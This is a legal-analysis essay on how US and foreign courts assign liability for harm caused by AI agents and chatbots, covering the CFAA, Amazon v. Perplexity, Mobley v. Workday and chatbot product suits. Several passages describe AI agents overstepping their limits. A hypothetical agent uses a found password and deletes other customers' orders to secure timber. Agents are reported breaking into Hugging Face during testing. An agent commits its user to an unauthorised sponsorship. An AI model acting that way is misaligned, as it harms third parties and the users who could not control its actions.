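*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) settled a disagreement among federal appeals courts over whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who misuse access they were given. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, looked up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He had a valid login, but police rules forbade personal use. The Eleventh Circuit upheld his conviction under its 2010 precedent. The Supreme Court reversed it by six votes to three, holding that the law covers people who enter files or databases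 that are off limits to them, but not people who use their permitted access for improper reasons.

The Court's answer came twenty years after the first ruling, although half of the splits that ended in Shauku's sample did so within about six years. The answer was also incomplete, because the Court left open in a footnote whether a computer owner can put data off limits by contract or policy alone, without a technical barrier such as a password. Disputes over AI agents will often depend on that question, because a website's terms may forbid an agent that logs in with a customer's password.

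### Four features compared

| Question | Source of law | Ready text | Repeat-player defendants | Technical change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | State | Section 402A, early | Manufacturers, who did not defend the old rule in *Greenman* | Slow | About 42 states in roughly a decade |
| Design defects | State | Two conflicting Restatements | Manufacturers, active | Varied by product | States divided for decades |
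| Platform immunity | Federal | 1996 statute | Platforms, active | Fast | Broad agreement for almost 27 years, then a split |
| Amazon as seller | State | Section 402A and state statutes, mostly written for shops | Amazon, active | Fast | Two high courts for Amazon, one against |
| Exceeding computer access | Federal | 1986 statute | Few; many defendants were individuals | Fast | Four circuits on each side, then a Supreme Court ruling after 20 years |

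These five histories are a weak basis for prediction. Anyone choosing them now knows how they turned out, and famous splits are easier to recall than doctrines nobody disputed. Three of the five concern section 402A, so they are not independent. Five histories are also too few to separate the effects of four features, particularly when ratings such as "fast" are a matter of judgement. Even a single history is open to dispute: Graham's *Strict Products Liability at 50* (2014) gives four accounts of section 402A, which place different weight on scholars, victims' lawyers, the practical needs of certain cases and the contest between tort and warranty. Graham thinks recurring biases in histories of tort law have hidden all but the usual account. The counts of splits and state rulings are better for estimating odds, while the histories are more useful for showing how a particular feature affected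 events.

The Supreme Court can resolve disagreements among courts over federal law, but it has not always done so quickly. It took twenty years to settle what "exceeds authorized access" means in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and it declined to decide whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations when a case raised the question. State courts largely agreed on strict product liability in half that time, even though no higher court could impose an answer on all of them.

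Courts seem to have adopted strict product liability quickly largely because section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts gave them a ready text, though the text helped only with the problem its drafters had in mind. Judges could adopt it in one sentence and apply it to contaminated food, but it did not settle when a car's design was defective or whether a website was a seller. Timing also mattered, because the second Restatement reached most states before they had a rule of their own, while the third arrived after thirty years of precedent and some statutes. This history favours an early text on AI agents, such as one from the American Law Institute's current project, but an early text may also address the wrong problems.

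The behaviour of repeat players fits the settlement models fairly well. Amazon settled before Pennsylvania's high court could rule, but kept litigating in Texas and won. One company's choices in two cases are weak evidence, however. Online platforms had an early precedent in their favour and good reason to cite it in each new suit. Van Buren's case was different because he was appealing a criminal conviction. In a civil suit, a company worried about the outcome could have paid him to drop the appeal. AI developers are unlikely to repeat the manufacturers' oversight in *Greenman* because they already follow these cases closely.

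Once courts had agreed on a rule, technical change was slow to unsettle it. Courts applied *Zeran* to platforms that worked very differently from AOL's message boards, and the Third Circuit departed from it only after the Supreme Court gave it a new argument. A rule for AI agents that developers or deployers like could likewise outlast the systems that the first judges had in mind. Technical change had a quicker effect where courts had not yet agreed on a rule. Amazon combined a warehouse, a payment service and a shopfront, which did not fit the older idea of a seller. Judges in Texas and Louisiana reached opposite conclusions about whether it was one, within three years of each other.

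## Rulings on whose act an AI agent's act is

The Texas and Louisiana high courts disagreed about which company counts as the seller when a product is sold on Amazon's website. When an AI system causes harm, courts face the similar question of whose act it was, and they usually have to answer it before they ask whether anyone was careless.

The deletion of the sawmill's records could be the act of the employee who gave the instruction, the furniture maker that deployed the agent, the firm that built the model, or nobody. If it were nobody's act, the sawmill would bear the loss, as it would if lightning had struck its servers. A company that blames the AI system is in effect asking for that result.

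When an employee uses an agent, treating its act as the user's usually still makes the business that deployed it liable, because employers are responsible for what their employees do at work. Whether the act counts as the user's matters more for consumers, because a shopper who sends an agent to a website has no employer to share liability and may face the website's claim alone.

### Amazon's injunction against Perplexity

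Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant that can find and buy products through a shopper's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to add a line of text identifying the Assistant, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, and in November 2025 it sued in federal court in San Francisco under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute.

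On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that depends partly on whether the plaintiff is likely to win. She thought that question was close. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way.

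Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Power Ventures ran a website for managing several social networks at once, and its users had let it use their Facebook accounts. It kept doing so after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. It compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun, whom the bank can throw out despite the friend's permission. By the same logic, shoppers could not authorise Perplexity to enter a store that had told it to stay out.

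*When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, objected that the order ignored Comet's role as the shopper's delegate, which was the new feature of the case. Power Ventures also had its users' permission, but it sent messages through Facebook from its own systems. According to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), the injunction never took effect because Chesney and then the Ninth Circuit put it on hold.

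### The Ninth Circuit's answer

At the hearing in June 2026, the judges were unsure which comparison to use. Judge Eric Tung suggested the user might be handing a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 Act was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters story on Stockopedia.

On August 4 the panel vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion began with how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The browser runs on the shopper's own computer and fetches a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers determine the next step and send back an instruction, which the Assistant carries out on the page. Perplexity's servers never contact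 Amazon's servers.

The panel concluded that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers, either directly or by using the Assistant as its tool. In its view, the shopper enters them with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not itself be the one entering, because the Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and that word refers to persons. Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

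Calling the Assistant a tool did not settle whose act it was, because the panel still had to decide who was using it. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were steering the Assistant, while Perplexity compared it to a browser feature that fills in a shopper's address. The panel sided with Perplexity because the shopper starts the task and the shopper's browser does the communicating.

The panel said *Power Ventures* was mainly about authorisation and had assumed, without much analysis, that the company itself gained access. Comet more closely resembled the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 trial court case. That extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The panel acknowledged that the Assistant is more active than the extension but found that neither company's servers had communicated with the website.

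The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil suit because the same words define the crime. The panel worried that if Perplexity had broken into Amazon, shoppers who used Comet might be criminals for helping it. Concern about ordinary computer users also influenced the Supreme Court in *Van Buren*.

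California's statute defines access more broadly, but the panel held that it too concerns the person who gains access or causes it, so the state claim failed with the federal one. The word "causes" gave Amazon a better argument under the state statute, since Perplexity's servers determined each click. A California court that gives the word more weight could find that Perplexity caused the access.

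### Where the browser runs

The result depends heavily on software design. OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent released in 2025, ran its browser on OpenAI's own servers. Suppose one shopper uses Comet and another uses an agent like Operator to buy the same toaster, with the same instruction. The two purchases would look almost identical to Amazon. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, however, the Comet user clearly entered Amazon's computers, while in the other case the developer may have entered them, because its servers contacted Amazon directly.

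Ropes & Gray and Wilson Sonsini both advise developers to keep their own servers from contacting other companies' websites. Developers can easily follow this advice for a shopping assistant, but less easily for an agent that works overnight while the user's laptop is closed or one that splits a job among thousands of subagents.

Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls two older disputes over who had performed an act online. In the *Cablevision* copyright case, a cable company recorded programmes on its own equipment at customers' request, and the court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. In 2007, Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy up scarce concert tickets, although the brokers apparently operated it. Goldman thinks the cases might be consistent if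 a supplier becomes the legal actor once it helps its customers enough. But nobody knows how much help is enough, and he expects courts to reach inconsistent results, at great expense to defendants.

### What the panel left undecided

Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The panel did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's acts, and it left open whether a developer with more control could be the one gaining access. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the panel did not decide the question of authorisation, or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the Act requires. The panel was also judging only Amazon's chances on an early record, before trial.

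Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and followed *Power Ventures*. It also argued that the opinion might "occupy the field" where there was little other case law, in effect a warning of lock-in (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). A software industry association supported Amazon, arguing that the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control and left it unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on September 10, according to Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026), and the case went back to Chesney's court.

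Amazon then switched from hacking law to contract law in an amended complaint filed on September 21, and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Since the panel's answer rested on how Comet works, new evidence on that point could change it. Amazon also blocked Meta's agent Muse from its store. Muse users saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violates the conditions Amazon's customers have agreed to.

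The panel had left room for this strategy by noting that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A similar change of claim worked for LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that hiQ, a data company, probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by copying public LinkedIn profiles. The trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction to end the dispute.

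Amazon's contract, however, is with its shoppers. To hold Perplexity liable for violations of Amazon's terms, Amazon must show that Perplexity accepted the terms itself or wrongfully induced shoppers to break them. Under the inducement theory, Perplexity could be liable even if the panel is right that the shopper is the one entering the store. Amazon could also sue the shoppers, though few retailers want to sue their own customers.

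Other federal courts have sometimes looked beyond the person who directly accessed a computer. Schwarz, in *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, discusses *Ryanair v. Booking Holdings*, in which the airline accused a travel company of obtaining its fares through other firms. The Delaware trial court accepted that a company can violate the Act by directing or inducing someone else's access. A jury sided with Ryanair in 2024, but the judge set the verdict aside in January 2025 because the airline had not proved the required $5,000 loss. If another appeals court applied the inducement theory to an AI agent, it would probably create a split with the Ninth Circuit.

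### Software that does an employer's job

*Mobley v. Workday* is also before a federal judge in San Francisco, and it points toward holding the software company responsible. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

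American employment discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, meaning people or companies that act on its behalf, not AI systems. Workday argued that it only supplies tools and that its customers decide whom to hire. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in July 2024 on a motion to dismiss. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, and Lin ruled that this, if true, was enough to make Workday their agent.

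Lin distinguished software of this kind from a spreadsheet or an email program. An employer may use a spreadsheet to sort applicants, but the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to reject. She also thought it should make no difference whether Workday screened applicants with AI or with a person reading résumés in an office. She wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers could "gut" discrimination law. However, she dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers.

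In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over, who could then join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered, so the group could be huge. Her decision allowed the claims to proceed together but did not settle whether the software discriminates.

California's Supreme Court had already accepted similar reasoning in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), a case about medical screening of job applicants that did not involve AI. Answering a question certified by the Ninth Circuit, it held that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable under the state's discrimination statute for work it does as an employer's agent. The delegation theory therefore has support from a state high court, though only for discrimination claims.

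### A company's own statements

Courts have also had to decide whose words a chatbot or a search summary produces, although these systems are not AI agents.

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

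In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

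The German ruling of June 2026 went further in one respect by treating the AI search summaries as Google's own statements, even though users could check the sources. German courts have generally held search engines liable for unlawful material on the pages they list only if they had been notified of a clear violation. A company that makes the statement itself does not have that protection.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a trial judge in the American state of Georgia gave more weight to warnings to users. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon realised that the story was false. The Georgia and German courts disagree about when a company must pay for what its system writes, but neither held that the system, rather than the company,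 was responsible.

No court in these cases has accepted that the system itself is responsible. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement also treats AI systems as having no legal personality, and a California statute, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

### When the agent departs from its instructions

The Comet shopper asked for a product and the Assistant went to look for it. Suppose instead that the furniture maker tells its agent to keep the workshop supplied with timber for six months. In the fourth month the sawmill runs short and turns down the agent's order. The agent finds a sawmill employee's password in an old email, logs in as that employee and deletes other customers' orders to free up stock. The sawmill loses $1 million. Nobody at the furniture maker or the model firm told the agent to use the password or delete the orders.

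The Ninth Circuit's reasoning works poorly here. If the agent is the furniture maker's tool, the furniture maker entered the sawmill's system. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, and the furniture maker never meant to use a stolen password. If the model firm's servers chose each step, a court might find that the firm entered the system, but the firm did not intend it either. The break-in could easily be nobody's act under the Act. The sawmill would then need a tort claim, which the panel did not address. A person who uses an ordinary tool is usually liable for harm only if they used it carelessly, so calling the agent a tool might not help the sawmill there either.

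The delegation theory works better when an agent departs from its instructions, because it doesn't require that anyone ordered the particular act. No employer is said to have told Workday to reject older applicants. The furniture maker delegated the job of buying timber, and the agent stole the password to do that job. If a purchasing company ran the agent as a service, a court following *Mobley* could treat that company as having done the job badly. The theory fits the model firm less well, since that firm sold a general-purpose system and never agreed to buy timber for anybody. The theory also depends on a statute that makes an employer's agents liable alongside the employer. Tort law has no such provision, although companies are liable for their own wrongs when they act for someone else.

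The chatbot in *Moffatt* contradicted the airline's policy, which was a mild departure, and the tribunal still made the airline pay. Applied to the stolen password, the tribunal's approach would hold the furniture maker responsible for what its agent did in the course of the company's business. But Rivers found Air Canada careless, and a furniture maker that had supervised its agent closely could argue that it had not been careless. A judge who followed the German court's approach might not need to find carelessness, but would have to extend reasoning about published statements to a break-in.

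These differences determine whether victims can collect. If a court attributes the agent's act to a consumer who gave it a one-line instruction, the sawmill may have a good claim against someone with only $5,000 in savings. A vendor or deployer is more likely to have insurance.

### How far the rulings reach

The Ninth Circuit's reading of "access" has the most authority, because it binds the circuit's later panels and federal trial courts in nine western states. But it covers only one element of one federal statute and one kind of software. The panel's view of the California statute is only a prediction of how the state's highest court would read it.

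Lin's rulings in *Mobley* do not bind other judges, and one of them considered only Mobley's allegations. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decisions do not bind even its own members, and German courts are generally free to disagree with one another. None of these decisions is a state high court ruling on liability for AI agents, so the count toward the ten jurisdictions needed for convergence is still zero.

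The "tool" label's persuasive effect could exceed its formal authority. The phrase is short and comes from a federal appeals court in a field with almost no competing precedent. Lawyers for AI companies will quote it in negligence and contract cases, probably without the sentences that limit it. *Zeran* spread from a similar position, although the Fourth Circuit's opinion had no such limits. So far, only the panel itself appears to have extended the label, from the federal statute to California's. No court seems to have applied it to a tort claim by early December 2026, but four months is too short for much copying to show.

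Workday could cite the label too, but it would not gain much, because Lin treated the company as the employers' agent and its software as the means by which it did the work. A higher court could therefore accept that Comet's Assistant and Workday's software are both tools, and still hold that shoppers use the Assistant while Workday itself uses its software.

Calling an AI agent a tool may even hurt its developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI had set the task and was running the agents itself, so there was no outside customer to treat as the user. If the agents were tools, they were OpenAI's, which would support the advocacy group LASST's suit against the company.

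## Negligence and product liability in AI cases

Even if a court decides that the deletion of the sawmill's records was the model firm's own act, the sawmill still has to show why the firm should pay, usually by proving that the firm was careless or sold a defective product. Judges and juries have begun to decide such claims, but mostly in cases about chatbots, social media and cars.

### Chatbots as products

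The first important ruling came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google over her son's death. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida allowed several claims to proceed, including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

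The defendants argued that software cannot be a product. The judge held that Character.AI is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app, but not for claims that arise from "ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). A missing age check would be a defect in the app, while a character's opinion about death would be an idea or expression. Many complaints are hard to classify, because the way a company trains a chatbot to hold a user's attention also affects what it says.

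Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) links this reasoning to federal litigation over social media addiction, where the platforms had argued that they were services, not products. In a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, California trial judge McLaughlin (2023) avoided the issue by accepting the plaintiffs' allegation that the Uber app was a product and leaving them to prove it later. McLaughlin noted that a California trial court's written rulings have no value as precedent.

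The judge in *Garcia* refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The case later settled, which left the allegations behind the ruling untested.

### The suits against OpenAI

In February 2026, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (Murphy, 2026) brought twelve suits over ChatGPT before a single judge in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The order also put challenges to the complaints on hold, which postponed any ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

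The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes eight of the suits, based on the plaintiffs' motion. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four of the eight rely on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. Plaintiffs using this theory don't have to prove what a reasonable AI company would have done, but they need a suitable statute, and statutes differ from state to state.

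The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, who died at 16. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, his parents allege a defective design and a failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence, so they could still win if the court decided that ChatGPT is not a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the strict liability claim depends on what an ordinary customer would expect. This is the consumer expectations test, and the states are divided on it.

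OpenAI mainly disputes causation. It says ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). If a jury accepts this argument, OpenAI will win whichever liability standard applies.

Another pair of suits could lead two courts in the same city to different conclusions about the same chatbot and the same killing. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had discussed his delusions with ChatGPT, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second suit. He refused on April 13, 2026, finding substantial doubt that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one, according to Daily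 Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Hagens Berman, a plaintiffs' law firm, quotes his view that negligence and product liability questions about new technology "do not represent state law questions better resolved by state courts".

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). *Garcia* does not bind other federal trial judges in Florida, so federal judges within the state could disagree about its product law. In May 2026, Google moved to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing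 that the changing outputs of chatbots are unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)).

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the attorneys general used the same outside lawyers and filed separate complaints with long identical passages. The cases may therefore be a useful test of whether courts converge, because differences in the facts will explain less of any disagreement among the judges than usual.

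### A distracted driver and a defective car

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

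In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent at fault and McGee responsible for the rest. Compensation came to about $130 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. Tesla also owed $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant.

Tesla appealed. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (凤凰网, 2026). They asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, the limit they say Florida law requires. That would reduce what Tesla owes from $243 million to about $172 million. They also argued that huge punitive awards discourage useful innovation. Florida's attorney general is also suing OpenAI, so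 a state's position on AI liability can depend on the product.

Few crash cases get this far. Tesla settled another Autopilot death suit in September 2026 (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit also undid a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims (Law360, *Transpo Tracker*), but that case was about advertising.

### What counts as reasonable care

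Courts have decided less about how careful an AI company must be. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* thought Air Canada had been careless, while the Georgia judge in *Walters* found that the plaintiff had not shown what more a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Juries do not give reasons, so other companies cannot learn from the verdict which features to remove.

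*Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026), a practising litigator's assessment, expects jurisdictions to reach different answers. No federal standard defines reasonable care for AI, so judges and juries will have to work it out from industry practice, expert witnesses and companies' own policies. If the model firm promised publicly that its agents would always confirm deletions, the sawmill could use the promise against it. Judges may also disagree about whether a user's mistake breaks the chain of causation or is something the developer should have foreseen.

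| Case | Law and stage | System | Decision | Agreement or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) | Florida law, federal court; motion to dismiss, later settled | Chatbot | App is a product where the defect is in the app | Agrees with *Argast*; OpenAI and Google dispute the idea in other suits |
| *Argast v. Uber* (2023) | California state court; tentative ruling on the complaint | Ride-hailing app | Alleging that the app is a product is enough | Agrees with *Garcia* |
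| ChatGPT cases (2026) | California state court; coordination order | Chatbot | Twelve suits go to one judge | No decision on liability in the order |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* (2026) | Federal court in California; request to dismiss or pause refused | Chatbot | Suit continues beside the state case | Possible conflict over the same killing |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | British Columbia; final small-claims decision | Chatbot | Airline was careless; customer need not double-check | Conflicts in approach with *Walters* |
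| *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) | Georgia state court; judgment before trial | Chatbot | No proof of negligence; warnings counted for OpenAI | Conflicts in approach with *Moffatt* |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* (2026) | California; jury verdict | Social media | Negligent design | Opposite result to the New York case, on a different theory |
| New York platform-addiction case | New York law, federal court; dismissed | Social media | Product liability requires physical injury | Compatible with *Garcia*, which concerned a death |
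| *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) | Florida law, federal court; jury verdict, on appeal | Car | Tesla 33 per cent at fault | Nobody disputes that a car is a product |

All of these decisions come from trial courts or a small-claims tribunal, so none counts toward the ten jurisdictions needed for convergence. They also conflict less than they seem to. A court could accept the results of both *Moffatt* and *Walters*, since *Moffatt* was about a customer misled by a company's own website and *Walters* was about false statements ChatGPT made about a man to someone else.

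### What carries over to agents

None of the cases in the table concerns an AI agent in the sense used here. Cases outside the table that do, such as *Perplexity*, have mostly depended on computer-access law.

*Garcia* would be easier to apply to the sawmill's case than to a chatbot's words. Deleting a file expresses no idea, so the model firm could not easily argue that the harm came from expression. Causation would also be simpler, because no distressed or violent person's decision came between the software's output and the loss.

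The type of harm is a bigger obstacle. Garcia's son died, while the sawmill lost records worth $1 million. In the New York ruling described in Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the judge dismissed claims about addictive platform design because state law requires physical injury for product liability. A judge who applied that rule strictly would dismiss the sawmill's product claim even if they accepted the agent as a product.

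*Benavides* is closer in other ways. The victims were strangers who had never agreed to Tesla's terms, and a person was supposed to be supervising the machine. The jury still blamed Tesla for a third of the harm. A developer whose agent asks a tired employee to approve hundreds of actions a day could face a similar argument, though a jury might just as well put most of the blame on the human, as the Miami jury did.

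### Four proposals for the sawmill's claim

Scholars disagree about which part of tort law should govern harms caused by agents. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers of general-purpose models. Product liability may not apply to a developer that gives a model away or only runs it internally. For instance, OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face and had not sold them to anyone.

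Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. Courts would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. They would also adopt a malfunction rule, under which a victim could take a case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model did something like a crime or clearly performed less safely than people may legitimately expect.

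The malfunction rule would help the sawmill, which cannot find out how the model firm trained its system. But the sawmill might still lose if the court treated its loss as purely economic. Deleting a year of orders while looking for duplicates is more like a clerical mistake than a crime, so the wider duty might not apply. If the agent had used a stolen password, the sawmill would have a much stronger claim.

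*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that existing law needs only limited changes because AI agents resemble ordinary products in most respects. The most concrete proposal is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Suppose the agent assumed that every record belonged to the furniture maker because the model firm's training data contained few examples of ordering systems shared by many customers. The sawmill could then recover without proving carelessness or proposing a safer design, so courts would avoid the states' long disagreement over design defects.

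Every copy of a model has the same training data, so a court could not find a defect in that data by comparing copies. A judge would need some other standard for adequate data. Weighing the cost of better data against the harm it would prevent would reopen much of the dispute over design defects.

Herbosch also compares uncertainty about AI's causal role with medical malpractice, where nobody may know whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. Some states let patients recover for a lost chance. By analogy, if better training had a 40 per cent chance of preventing the deletion, the sawmill might recover $400,000.

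In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review, Gabriel Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability to the development and deployment of advanced AI by treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. A developer would then have to pay for harm even if it had been careful. Weil would also allow punitive damages when an accident revealed a risk too large for anyone to insure. If the deletion had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss from that risk would be another $10 million.

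This approach gives the sawmill its best chance of collecting the full $1 million, and it addresses Hawthorne's concern that reasonable care may not prevent every accident. But strict liability for dangerous activities normally covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. A judge might accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe but still consider a deleted order book an ordinary business risk.

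Ramakrishnan objects that developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. Suppose releasing a model earns its developer $10 million, gives other people $50 million in benefits and causes $20 million in accidents despite every reasonable precaution. The release has a net benefit to society of $40 million. A developer liable for all the accidents would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it would withhold it. Under negligence, it would release the model and the victims would bear the loss.

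Under the fourth proposal, the rule would depend on how the person and the agent worked together. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had authorised outreach but not the sponsorship.

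Yao distinguishes three kinds of AI use. In ordinary tool use, a person controls each step, and ordinary product law would apply. In collaborative planning, the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the reverse, and courts would borrow from the law on independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. In autonomous drift, the agent changes its intermediate goals or takes unvetted steps without checking with the user. Courts would then use strict product liability and the rule on employees' "frolics", under which an employer is not liable when an employee abandons the job for private business.

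Under this scheme, the sawmill's case would depend heavily on the agent's log. If the agent had listed the records and the furniture maker's employee had approved the deletion, the furniture maker would probably be responsible. If the agent had deleted them without asking, a court might call this drift and consider the model firm's liability. The scheme's weakness is its comparison with employees. When a human employee goes on a frolic, the victim can at least sue the employee. An agent has no money, so the sawmill would need a valid product claim against the model firm, which it might not have in some states.

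### One rule or several

In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that choosing between negligence and product liability is the wrong aim. They think courts can usually manage without knowing how an AI system reached its decision, because the law already judges from the outside whether conduct was reasonable or a design was defective. The harder choice, in their view, is between a single liability rule for AI and different rules for different uses.

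Over the centuries, tort law has moved from many special rules toward a few general ones. Abraham and Sharkey think AI should reverse this trend. They want courts and legislatures to use negligence, product liability, strict liability or special statutes, depending on the setting and the harm. They find it unworkable to treat all AI as a product, all as a service, or all as immune in the way that Section 230 protects platforms.

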